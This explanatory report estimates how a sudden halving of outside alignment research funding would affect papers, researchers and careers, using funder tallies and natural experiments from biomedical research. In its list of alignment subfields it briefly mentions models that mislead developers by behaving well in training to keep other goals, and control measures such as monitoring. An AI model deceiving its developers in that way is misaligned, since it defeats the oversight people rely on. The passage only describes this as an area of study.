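# How a sudden drop in alignment research funding would play out over ten years

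## Who pays for alignment research and what a sudden drop would mean

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that does and funds this research, describes the goal in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as AI that acts on human intent without harmful side effects and that people can still oversee and control. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so researchers keep needing to develop new ones.

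Alignment researchers work at the companies that build AI, at universities and at independent nonprofits. The companies pay their own staff. Nearly everyone else relies on a handful of foundations and wealthy donors, with a little government funding. As of late 2026, one grantmaker supplies over half of the money on the fullest public list. That money could disappear suddenly, but it is hard to say how long the loss would take to affect the number of papers, trained people or safety methods ready for use, because no one has measured this directly.

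The field has no agreed map. Most of the work falls into eight overlapping subfields:

- Theory and agent foundations: mathematical work on what goals, beliefs and decisions amount to in an artificial agent, and on what anyone could prove about its behaviour.
- Interpretability: attempts to work out which computations inside a trained model produce its answers.
- Scalable oversight: ways for people, often with help from other AI systems, to judge work too long or too difficult for them to check unaided.
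- Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave.
- Robustness: the study of why models fail on unusual or hostile inputs, and of how to prevent it.
- Studies of deceptive behaviour: experiments on whether and when a model misleads its developers, for instance by behaving well in training so as to keep other goals.
- Control: safeguards that limit the damage a model can do even if it turns out to be misaligned, such as monitoring and restricted permissions.
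- Multi-agent safety: the study of what goes wrong when many AI systems deal with one another.

### Outside funding

Alignment research receives two kinds of funding. Outside funding comes from foundations, individual donors and governments, and includes what AI companies give to independent researchers. In-house funding is what those companies spend on their own safety staff and computing.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest tally of outside funding. Manifund, which runs an open platform for grants, updated the bulletin's table on November 1, 2026. The table lists thirteen funders with their giving in 2025 and their expected giving in 2026. The expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion.

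| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2% |
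| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 1% |
| Four smaller funders together | about $7m | $33m | 2% |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026, including $352 million in August alone. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million in 2025 across all causes. That is about a fifth of the year's total, which Manifund puts at more than $1 billion, though the share for AI grants may differ.

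Manifund calls many of the numbers in the table best guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an extrapolation from about $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June and had not listed by November. Astralis had raised a little over $60 million by August. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit and covers causes beyond AI. Using $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $60 million for Astralis, and last year's giving for Longview and Macroscopic lowers the total to about $1.48 billion and raises Coefficient's share to two-thirds. Some money is also counted twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that then makes its own grants. Manifund expects this double counting to have little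 effect on the overall picture.

A bigger difficulty is that the table also counts grants for AI governance, training programmes and computer security, and some rows overlap with biosecurity. Funding for alignment research in the strict sense is therefore smaller, but the table does not list it separately. The $1.85 billion is best treated as the pool of money for which alignment researchers compete with others.

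The table also leaves out government programmes. The best known is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and which now has £27 million. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, in fields from learning theory to economics. Its private backers include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a gift of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the fund. At that exchange rate the fund is worth about $36 million, or 2% of the table's 2026 column. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million, according to Manifund. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing worth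 $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

### In-house funding

AI companies publish much less about their own spending on alignment research. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly counted the leading companies' safety staff and concluded that all of them might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Compute use offers another way to estimate spending on safety work. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders should be able to track how compute is allocated. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company spent $8.945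 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Six per cent of that total is $537 million, or about $1.07 billion a year.

That figure is an upper limit, assuming spending continues at the first-half rate. The 6% does not apply to the cost of serving customers, which is presumably much of the bill, and one week may not be representative of a year. The figure also excludes salaries. Still, one company could plausibly spend several hundred million dollars a year on safety computing, more than any outside funder except Coefficient.

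It is also not always clear what counts as safety spending. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. Such monitoring protects a system in use but funds little new research.

OpenAI describes a division of labour in which companies do the research that needs their most advanced models and a great deal of computing, while independent teams pursue theory and ideas that don't fit any company's plans. If that is right, a cut in funding from outside the companies would affect work they have little reason to take over.

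### How a drop could start

The simplest cause of a sudden drop would be losing a main donor through a change of mind, a dispute or a death. If Coefficient stopped its AI grants and nobody stepped in, 54% of the listed money would disappear. If Moskovitz withdrew, the loss would be larger, because he also provided $29 million of the SFF's main round in 2026, according to Manifund. Other donors might want to fill the gap, but they would need people to judge the proposals. By Manifund's count, Coefficient employs about 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff at the thirteen funders, so its departure would also remove over half of the field's grantmaking staff. Coefficient names staff time as its main constraint, ahead of money.

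An organization can have several funders and still depend mostly on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the nonprofit lab's 2025 commitments as coming from a diverse group of five principal funders. A copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page shows that $28.7 million came from a single Coefficient grant. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, was more hopeful in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). He said that effective altruists, the donor movement behind much of this giving, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The 2026 figures for AI safety only partly support this. Coefficient's share of the listed money was about 72% in 2025 and fell in 2026, but mostly because of new pledges that funders have yet to pay out in full.

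A government programme could also end after an election or a spending review. Total funding would fall very little, but the field would lose UK AISI's process for finding and vetting projects, which OpenAI relied on when it gave money to the Alignment Project. This would mainly hurt academics in mathematics, economics and similar fields who have no other tie to alignment donors.

A crash in AI shares is the most complicated case, because it could hit many funders at once. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that Nvidia's shares had a roughly 15% chance of losing more than half their value within a year. He based this on option prices, which then implied yearly swings of about 60% in the share price. A textbook lognormal model gives between 12% and 20%, depending on the drift one assumes. Many safety donors had fortunes tied to AI companies, and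 other speculative assets would probably fall in the same months, so their capital might halve. Todd expected the funding shortfall to be noticeable but milder than the one in 2023, after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. He also thought a crash would probably slow AI development, which would partly offset the harm by leaving more time for safety work.

The exposure he described is now easier to trace. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Todd believed Good Ventures still held shares in Facebook's owner, Meta. Longterm Wiki lists Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's founding donor, as another early Anthropic investor but does not establish whether he still holds the shares. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation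 and the SFF make up 71% of the 2026 column. Astralis, by contrast, takes no money from major AI companies or their staff. Coefficient and Good Ventures have also said that any equity they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies will by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so those investments will not add to the exposure.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added a much larger pool of potential funding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. At the offer price of $83, the total would be $136 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the total by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all thirteen funders together expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The seven founders have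 separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but that promise is not binding and can be revoked.

Little of this is alignment funding yet, and most of it may never be. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until the following November, and most of the recipients are undecided. But the expectation of this money is already affecting decisions. Coefficient Giving writes that it is building up the field now partly so that organisations will be ready for a wave of new donors. If those donors never arrive, the field will have hired more people than its funding can support, even if no existing grant has shrunk.

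The autumn of 2026 gave a mild example of a fall in donors' wealth. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, November 19, at $97.17 and fell 8.5% the next day. By the close on November 23 they stood at $87.64, about 5.6% above the offer price, and by Canelakes's reckoning the $156 billion pool had shrunk to about $144 billion. Pollard reports that high borrowing costs and turmoil at Nvidia had also left sceptics doubtful about how much money donors would have to give. Manifund last updated its figures on November 1, before Anthropic's shares began trading, so they don't reflect these swings. A donor's risk also depends a good deal on which company's shares the donor holds. On November 23 the Nasdaq jumped by roughly 6% on the news that Jensen Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%.

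A deep crash would also reduce in-house funding, though probably later. AI companies rely on investors to pay for computing that they have ordered years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's listing documents, finds $131 billion on hand before the share sale and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. With those reserves, Anthropic could choose to keep its safety teams through a bad year or two, but it would be under pressure to meet its commitments. A company with smaller reserves would have less choice. Companies could cut their gifts to independent researchers early, because those gifts are small and optional. A crash that hits both donors and AI companies would be worse than the loss of a single donor, because a researcher whose nonprofit closes can ordinarily hope for a job at an AI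 company, and that becomes harder if the companies stop hiring in the same year.

### The reference shock

Because these cases differ so much, we estimate delays for one fixed example, the reference shock. In it, outside funding halves within twelve months, stays there for three years, and then returns to its old level over the next two. Funding here means new money committed in a year, which is what funders usually announce; organisations receive the cash later. In-house funding continues as it would have without the shock. A general crash in AI shares would be harsher because it would reduce in-house funding too.

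On Manifund's numbers, commitments would fall from $1.85 billion a year to about $930 million. If funding falls and recovers in straight lines, the shortfall is a quarter of a year's funding during the fall, one and a half years' worth at the bottom and half a year's worth during the recovery. The total is 2.25 years of funding at the original rate, or about $4.2 billion. The loss would be larger if funding would have kept growing without the shock.

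Half is a convenient figure for the drop, and close to what would happen if Coefficient left and nobody replaced it. The field would still have more than the roughly $566 million that the same table shows for 2025. The shock would therefore fall mainly on organisations that have just expanded in the expectation of continued funding. FAR.AI planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. BlueDot went from 6 staff to 20 in six months and wants about 50. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity. Their salary and lease commitments would not automatically fall with their income.

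### Why a cut does not act at once

An organisation that loses a funder can usually keep operating for a while on its reserves and on grants already promised. This period is called its runway. A lab that spends $10 million a year, with $5 million in the bank and $15 million still to come from existing grants, has a runway of two years. If it cuts spending by a quarter, the same money lasts two years and eight months.

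Multi-year grants account for much of this cushion. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that works on control and deceptive behaviour, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. FAR.AI's large grant runs for three years from September 2025. Suppose, as a simplification, that every organisation is funded by three-year grants, that a third of them come up for renewal each year, and that new commitments halve overnight. Spending would then be down 17% after one year, 33% after two and 50% after three. With one-year grants, it would fall by half in the first year. Spending would also recover slowly, because restored commitments would take up to three years to have their full effect.

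Runway is uneven, however. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so the best protected organisations are the ones that raised money just before the cut. People at the edge of the field have almost no protection. BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants average about $3,000 each, by Manifund's totals, and Alignment Project awards start at £50,000. Runway also depends on how firm the funding commitments are. A foundation with cash will normally pay a signed grant, but the value of a pledge of shares depends on their price when they are sold.

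Work in progress also delays the visible effects of a cut, because a team that has finished its experiments will usually write them up even if its next grant falls through. Papers can therefore keep appearing for a while after the money stops. Knowledge lasts even longer. Researchers who lose their posts keep their skills for some time, published code stays available, and a developer that already uses a monitoring method can keep using it without the nonprofit that invented it. The developer loses the next method the nonprofit would have invented, but nobody will notice that loss for years.

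Some effects are immediate. A director who hears that the main funder is leaving can freeze hiring that day, even with two years of money in the bank. Larger reserves give the organisation more time to look for new donors, but they do little for the people it was about to hire.

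## Natural experiments on research output

Economists have studied how research output changed when governments changed the funding of fields other than alignment. The best of these studies are natural experiments, which compare researchers who lost funding with similar researchers who did not. Their estimates of lost output range from about 6% to 40%. Much of this variation depends on whether one researcher or a whole field lost funding, and on how easily researchers could replace it.

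### How the comparison works

Suppose that researchers in field A published 3.0 papers a year each before a cut and 2.8 after it. The loss looks like 0.2 papers. But in field B, which kept its money, output rose from 2.0 to 2.4 over the same years, perhaps because better software made everyone faster. If A had kept pace with B, it would have reached 3.4. The cut therefore cost 0.6 papers per researcher, three times the visible fall:

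(2.8 − 3.0) − (2.4 − 2.0) = −0.6

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The figure of 3.4 is the no-shock path, and actual output is about 18% below it. Comparing output with the no-shock path matters for alignment because the field is growing quickly, so its output could rise every year after a cut and still fall far short of what it would have been.

The calculation assumes that fields A and B would have moved in parallel without the cut. Nobody can check that directly, but the assumption is probably wrong if the fields were already diverging before the cut. Economists therefore often plot the gap between them for each year before and after the cut, which they call an event study. A flat line before the cut makes the assumption more plausible, and the shape of the line afterwards shows how long the effect took to appear.

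### Large cuts at 22 American universities

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, applied this method to data from 22 American research universities from 2001 to 2017. They used university accounts to identify everyone paid from a research grant and who funded the grant, then linked those people to patents, tax records and papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Papers outside biomedicine are missing, so the results on publications may not apply well to a computing field.

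The United States government funds research through hundreds of programmes, each for a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease. A programme counted as cut if its total funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later returned to its old level, with no change of more than 30% in either of the two years before the fall. Sixty-one programmes met these criteria, and another 210 that never had such a fall served as the comparison group. A researcher counted as affected if more than half of her funding had come from one of the 61. The sample ranged from professors to lab staff, with about 1,300 affected people and 16,700 unaffected ones. The comparison also controlled for anything that affected a whole university department in a given year.

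The history of the cuts suggests that Congress was not picking fields that had run out of ideas, where fewer papers would have been published anyway. A 2022 presentation by Babina and colleagues describes a programme for research on animal health that Congress had renewed until 2012. The 2009 budget cut it from $5 million to nothing, and the next year it got $3 million. Usually the government made such cuts because it wanted to spend more on something else. New companies and patents in the same areas, most of which have nothing to do with universities, also continued as before.

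The average programme lost about half of its funding, which is the size of the reference shock, though the money came back sooner.

| Outcome | Average change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Programme's total funding | about −50% | Back to its old level in under three years |
| Researcher's federal funding | −28% | Fell quickly and stayed down |
| Papers | −15% | From the second or third year after the cut |
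| Papers in high-impact journals | about 60% of the lost papers | From the second year, and stayed lower |
| Chance of a patent | roughly doubled | From the second year, for at least five years |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | −80% | Grew larger over time |

A dip of under three years in a field's funding affected individual researchers for at least five years, and they had not recovered when their programmes did. Someone whose grant ran out during the dip could in principle wait and apply again, but by then her graduate students might have moved to other projects and the team might have found a different funder. In the reference shock, funding takes six years to return to its old level, and on this evidence research output would take longer.

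Private money filled part of the gap. It rose by 29% in fields where private funders already paid for some of the work, although that estimate is only weakly significant. Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, half as much as their federal funding did. The number of papers therefore fell by about the same percentage as total funding.

The new money reduced the number of basic papers by 26%, hardly changed the number of applied papers, and increased the number of papers cited by a later patent by 29%. Companies that pay for university research usually want rights to the results, and some contracts forbid researchers to disclose confidential information without the company's approval. When a company owned one of the patents, it had also funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% by chance. If AI companies stepped in after a cut in alignment funding, research would probably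 shift in a similar way towards work they can use. Theory would probably suffer most, since OpenAI already describes it as a job for outsiders.

The 15% figure is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from about 4% to 27%. The year-by-year line for all papers is noisy, and Babina and colleagues advise caution about the average. When they allow for people in the same department or programme having good and bad years together, the overall fall is no longer statistically significant, but the falls in highly cited papers, basic papers and papers in high-impact journals remain significant. The loss is also smaller when counted by lab. The tables in their presentation imply that an affected lab shrank by about 14% and published about 6% fewer papers. Professors, whose output fell by 18%, account for the whole decline in papers.

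A recent grant did not give full protection either. Babina and colleagues write in their introduction that all the effects come from researchers without recent awards. This holds for patents but is less clear for papers. People whose grants were at least two years old published about 19% fewer papers, and people with newer grants published about 13% fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. One likely reason for the small gap is that the averages cover all the years after the cut, and many of the newer grants ran out during that time. For alignment organisations, this means that a three-year grant signed just before a funding shock would postpone the damage but might not prevent it.

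Funding increases had roughly the opposite effect. After 27 large temporary increases, researchers' federal funding rose by about 28% and their papers by about 12%, again with wide margins of error. This gives some reason to think restoring a budget brings papers back, at least from researchers who are still around to apply for funding.

For the reference shock, 15% is more likely to be too low than too high. Most professors keep their jobs when a grant ends, but researchers at nonprofits usually don't. The cuts were also narrow enough that affected people could look for money in neighbouring fields, and most programmes recovered in less time than the reference shock would take to begin easing. However, 15% could still be too high, because outside funding has grown so recently that some of the lost money would not yet have produced any research.

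### Why losing one grant costs so little

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Their data, according to *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, covered all training and standard grant applications from 1980 to 2000. The NIH scores each application and mostly funds those that score better than a cutoff. Applicants just on either side of the cutoff are nearly identical, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra paper over five years, a 7% increase.

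Jacob and Lefgren explained their result by saying that the losers found money elsewhere. That probably accounts for much of it, but a British study suggests that it doesn't account for all of it. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports no measurable difference in papers or citations between people who won an early-career award and people who applied without success. The winners later raised more research money, so the losers achieved similar results with less funding. The gap was 1.2 standard deviations for money that people raised as lead researchers and 0.6 for their total research income, perhaps because the losers joined projects that other people led.

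Both ways out depend on the rest of the field still having money. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, each publishes three papers a year with a grant and two without. If one researcher loses her grant and has an 80% chance of replacing it, her expected loss is 0.2 papers a year, or 7% of her output. If 50 researchers lose their grants in the same year and other funders have room for only ten, 40 people each publish one paper fewer, and the field's output falls by 13%. The average loss among those 50 is 0.8 papers, four times the expected loss for the researcher who lost her grant alone, even though a grant still adds one paper a year.

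The studies also differ in where the money goes. When the NIH turns down one applicant, it funds another, so the field as a whole may lose nothing, whereas when Congress halves a programme, nobody in that field gets the money that was cut. Jacob and Lefgren also measured only grants near the funding cutoff, while Babina and colleagues measured a loss that reached both strong and weak applicants. The two results are not far apart, since 7% lies inside the range of 4% to 27%.

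An alignment lab that the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns down can apply to Coefficient Giving, and its work may hardly suffer. If Coefficient stopped giving, the other twelve funders on Manifund's list would have to more than double their planned spending to make up the difference. The small effect that Jacob and Lefgren found is therefore a good guide to the ordinary turnover of grants but not to the reference shock.

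### Stem cells, a field three years old

Most of the fields in these studies were decades old, but human embryonic stem cell research was very young when it ran into trouble, which makes it the closest match for alignment. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, and by 2001 only a handful of laboratories had the skills to work with them.

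In August 2000 the NIH invited proposals for the first federal grants for human embryonic stem cell research. After the disputed presidential election that autumn, the new administration froze the planned grants. In August 2001 President Bush announced that researchers could have federal money, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. Most of those lines were contaminated with mouse cells and had little value for medicine. Anyone who wanted to work on new lines needed private money and a physically separate laboratory. Because no federal grants had gone out before the freeze, researchers lost funding they had expected rather than funding they already had.

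*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect by counting how many later papers, in the United States and abroad, cited the field's founding papers. For comparison, it did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that biologists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. American output of stem cell research was 35–40% lower than expected.

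The shortfall came quickly, mostly between 2001 and 2003, whereas papers at the 22 universities fell only from the second or third year. This is probably because an established field has a stock of half-finished projects it can still publish, which a three-year-old field lacks. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project in this field took six months to a year to reach publication. Established scientists could also easily switch to other work. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, "I'm limiting my effort in this field," because fundraising and separate facilities took so much time away from his other work.

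American output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Furman and colleagues credit researchers at elite universities and those who worked with partners abroad. Output at elite universities recovered almost completely, but output at other universities did not. Harvard and several others had raised money from private donors, and in the years after 2001 private funding for the field seems to have roughly matched public funding. The small sums involved helped, as federal spending on human embryonic stem cells was only about $24 million in 2005. State governments also promised money, but it came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey paid the first state research grants in December 2005, and by 2007 researchers had received only a small part of the money states had approved.

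The loss to science was probably smaller than 35–40%. Some of the work moved abroad, where Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support, and gains in foreign laboratories make the American shortfall look larger in the comparison. Counting citations to the founding papers also misses any research in new directions whose authors had no reason to cite them.

American stem cell research fell so fast because the field was young and its researchers could readily do something else. Both are true of alignment, whose researchers could take well-paid work making AI more capable. Alignment also lacks both of the stem cell field's routes to recovery. Private donors rescued the stem cell laboratories, but in the reference shock private donors are the ones who withdraw. Moving abroad would not help much either, because the same few foundations fund alignment research in many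 countries. The closest equivalent to a foreign partner would be an AI company, and academics with good contacts at one would probably do better than newcomers without them. If the stem cell pattern holds, well-connected groups would return to normal about three years after finding new money, and lesser-known ones might never recover.

### From the start of a grant to its papers

A cut in new grants can't reduce output until the missing grants would have produced something. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, a study mainly about the use of AI in writing proposals, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how long American federal grants take to produce papers. Grants that started in 2011, 2015 and 2020 all followed much the same pattern, with the number of papers per grant rising fast, peaking about two to four years after the start and then slowly declining.

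Grants keep producing papers for years after they start. Qian and colleagues could follow the 2011 grants for 14 years. One year after the start, about 35% of the National Science Foundation's grants and 25% of the NIH's had produced at least half of their eventual papers. After two years, the shares were still only about half and a third.

This fits the timing at the 22 universities well. When a programme stops making grants, most of the lost papers would have appeared two to four years later. Older grants keep producing papers in the meantime. On the federal timetable, the deepest loss of papers in the reference shock would begin around the third year and continue well after funders had started giving more again. Paper counts from the first two years would therefore show little of the harm.

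The lag in alignment is probably shorter. When a paper exists both as an online draft and in a journal, Qian and colleagues keep only the published version, so their lag includes the delay of peer review. Alignment researchers generally post their work as soon as they finish it, and an experiment on a language model can take weeks, while a medical study may take years. It seems reasonable to guess that output from experimental alignment work peaks one to two years after a grant starts. Theory may take longer, but no one has measured the lag for either.

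### Whether a cut removes the weak work

A count of papers is a useful measure only if the papers are worth having. Some people in the field doubt that they are, and would expect a cut to remove mostly work that nobody needs.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the best-known version of the underlying argument in response to a suggestion that governments spend, say, $100 billion a year on alignment. He predicted that people doing alignment research in name only would soon make up more than 90% of the field. He argued that because ideas spread according to what the typical researcher can judge, not what the best can, the field would then adopt standards of success unrelated to usefulness, and new money would follow those standards. Competent people would have trouble finding one another, and newcomers would learn the wrong things. In his view, medicine can survive this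 because clinical trials eventually show what works, but alignment has no such test.

Critics replied that machine learning is huge, receives a lot of public money and still makes progress. They added that alignment's private funders also choose what to fund largely by superficial signs. Wentworth answered that research with quick, clear feedback, such as much of machine learning, tends to address problems people can already see coming, and that the dangerous problems are the ones that give no warning.

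Wentworth thought alignment's existing funders did far better than a government would, and better than no funding at all. He did not say that the field would be better off with less money than it has. But the funders on Manifund's list expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If a large influx of money produces weak projects, as his reasoning suggests, many of the weakest should be among the newest, and losing them would do little harm.

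At the 22 universities, the number of papers with above-median citations fell by 19% and the number with below-median citations fell by 12%, so about 62% of the missing papers came from the more cited half. This is evidence against the view that the cuts pruned weak work, since the least cited papers should then have fallen most. There is no sign that the cuts spared the best research, but the difference is modest and the margins of error overlap, so it would be wrong to say that they singled it out.

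The reason seems to be that the cuts most hurt researchers whose grants happened to be running out, which had little to do with their ability. Babina and colleagues found no significant difference in papers or patents between researchers with older and newer grants in programmes that kept their funding. Those who lost funding then turned to whoever would pay, and private funders had less use for basic research.

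This only partly answers Wentworth. Citations reflect what other researchers in the field value, and he argues that their judgement goes wrong when the field fills up with poor work, so a highly cited alignment paper could still be useless. Biomedical grants had also passed a demanding review, whereas alignment funders have been expanding very quickly with few staff, so a funding cut in alignment may remove more weak work.

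Jacob and Lefgren's result offers better support for selective cuts. If a grant just above the cutoff adds little, then a funder that ranks its applications well should lose little by cutting the lowest-ranked grants. This requires a funder that stays in the field and chooses what to cut. Good Science Project describes a study of what a 40% smaller NIH would have meant for new drugs, which relies on the same assumption because it removes the grants with the worst review scores.

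A donor who leaves stops funding strong and weak projects alike. If the donor were Coefficient, its grantmakers would go too, and they are among the people best placed to tell strong proposals from weak ones. Suppose Wentworth's gloomiest estimate were already true and only ten projects in a hundred were useful. Cutting fifty of the hundred without regard to quality would end about half of the useful work and leave the share of useful projects unchanged, at about five in fifty.

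## Natural experiments on researchers' careers

Paper counts can show how a funding cut affects research, but not what happens to the people who were doing it. Economists have used tax records and publication histories to follow scientists through late grants at American universities and the end of state funding in the former Soviet Union. In the American labs, a funding gap of a month or more pushed some junior people out of research for years. In the former Soviet Union, grants of $500 kept many scientists at work.

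### Late grants at American universities

The NIH usually awards its standard research grant, the R01, for four or five years, after which the head of the lab can apply to renew it. The money for a successful renewal sometimes comes late, because Congress has not passed a budget or reviewers wanted a better application. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) compares labs that waited more than 30 days with labs that had a shorter gap or none. Every lab in the study eventually got its money. About a fifth waited more than 30 days, and their typical wait was 88 days.

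The study followed about 4,200 people in 600 labs with one R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 labs with several. Tax records from 2005 to 2018 showed who had paid work in the United States and what they earned.

In labs with a single R01, a late renewal immediately raised people's chance of having no American job by 3 percentage points, and the effect lasted for at least five years. In labs renewed on time, the share without an American job rose by about 8 points, from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later. Tham and colleagues describe the effect of a late renewal as an increase of almost 40% because 3 points is nearly 40% of that rise. The margin of error for the 3-point estimate runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points.

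| Group | Change in chance of having no US job | Change in earnings of those who kept working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in single-R01 labs | +3.0 points | −20% |
| Graduate students and postdocs | +6.1 points | −20% |
| Technicians, undergraduates and other staff | +2.6 points | −34% |
| Faculty | +0.3 points (could be chance) | −5% (could be chance) |
| Everyone in labs with several R01s | −0.9 points (could be chance) | −6% (weak evidence) |

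Faculty usually have long contracts with the university, while the grant itself pays most postdocs. Postdocs therefore lost the most, and they were the people who would have run labs ten years later.

About half of the people the gap pushed out of American employment did not appear in the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. Among trainees, the share was about 70%. Few seem to have continued their research elsewhere, which would have reduced the loss to science. Of the 3-point rise, 2.6 points came from people who also published nothing in a typical year. Some technicians would have published little anyway, but nearly all of the rise among trainees also came from people who weren't publishing.

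They did not leave for better jobs either. Their chance of working at a university initially fell 5 percentage points relative to people in the other labs, but the gap closed within two years, mainly because people in those labs were leaving too. Their employment in industry rose by 2 points and then fell to 2 points below the comparison group's. Those who kept working in the United States moved between universities more often and earned less.

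The labs whose money came late don't appear to have been weaker. They had published more papers beforehand than the other labs, about 12 a year compared with 9. Each resubmission of an application did raise the chance of a gap by 12 percentage points, but the effect on employment hardly changed when Tham and colleagues compared labs with the same number of resubmissions.

In an earlier study, *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) found that labs with a single grant and a gap in funding spent about half as much as other labs over 16 months, and almost nothing in the worst month. Their spending caught up about nine months after the grant expired. Most of the reduction was in pay. Labs with several grants kept spending at a steady rate. The estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether there was an effect, so anyone judging these labs by their papers could easily have missed what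 was happening to their staff.

### What bridge funding would have to do

Longer gaps did no more harm than short ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no job in the US by 4.5 percentage points, while gaps of over 90 days raised it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Longer gaps are unlikely to be better for people, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be equal. The most likely explanation is that most of the damage happens early.

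Interviews with six lab heads support this. One described a technician who started looking for work when funding became uncertain and had taken another job by the time the money came. Another worked at a university whose union contract required that staff get six months' warning if funding was not secure. People therefore start to leave before the lab head knows whether the money will come, and bridge funding that takes three months to arrive may come after the lab's postdoc has left.

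Universities offer some bridge funding, but the lab heads thought the sums too small to save jobs, and a grants administrator told Tham that money for staff was harder to get than money for other things. The NIH's institute for imaging and bioengineering, NIBIB, set up bridge funding for researchers who were seeking the first renewal of their first R01, had scored within three percentile points of the cutoff, and could still revise the application. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* proposes up to six months of bridge money for anyone with a single R01, which the NIH would deduct from the renewed grant.

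The median single-R01 lab spent about $13,900 a month on pay, so bridge funding for 88 days would cost a modest sum, about $40,000. Labs with a gap had about eight members on average, so a 3-point effect means that roughly one person dropped out of American employment for every four late renewals. If bridge funding prevented all of these losses, it would cost about $160,000 per person, and much less if it were repaid from the renewed grant. But nobody has tested such a scheme by giving it to some labs and not others. If people leave because they doubt that the grant will come through, three months of pay may not persuade them to stay.

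Another option is to pay trainees directly, so their income doesn't depend on one lab's grant. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, found that NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised the chance of winning a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. This suggests fellowships help people stay in research, though it doesn't show how well they protect people during a funding cut.

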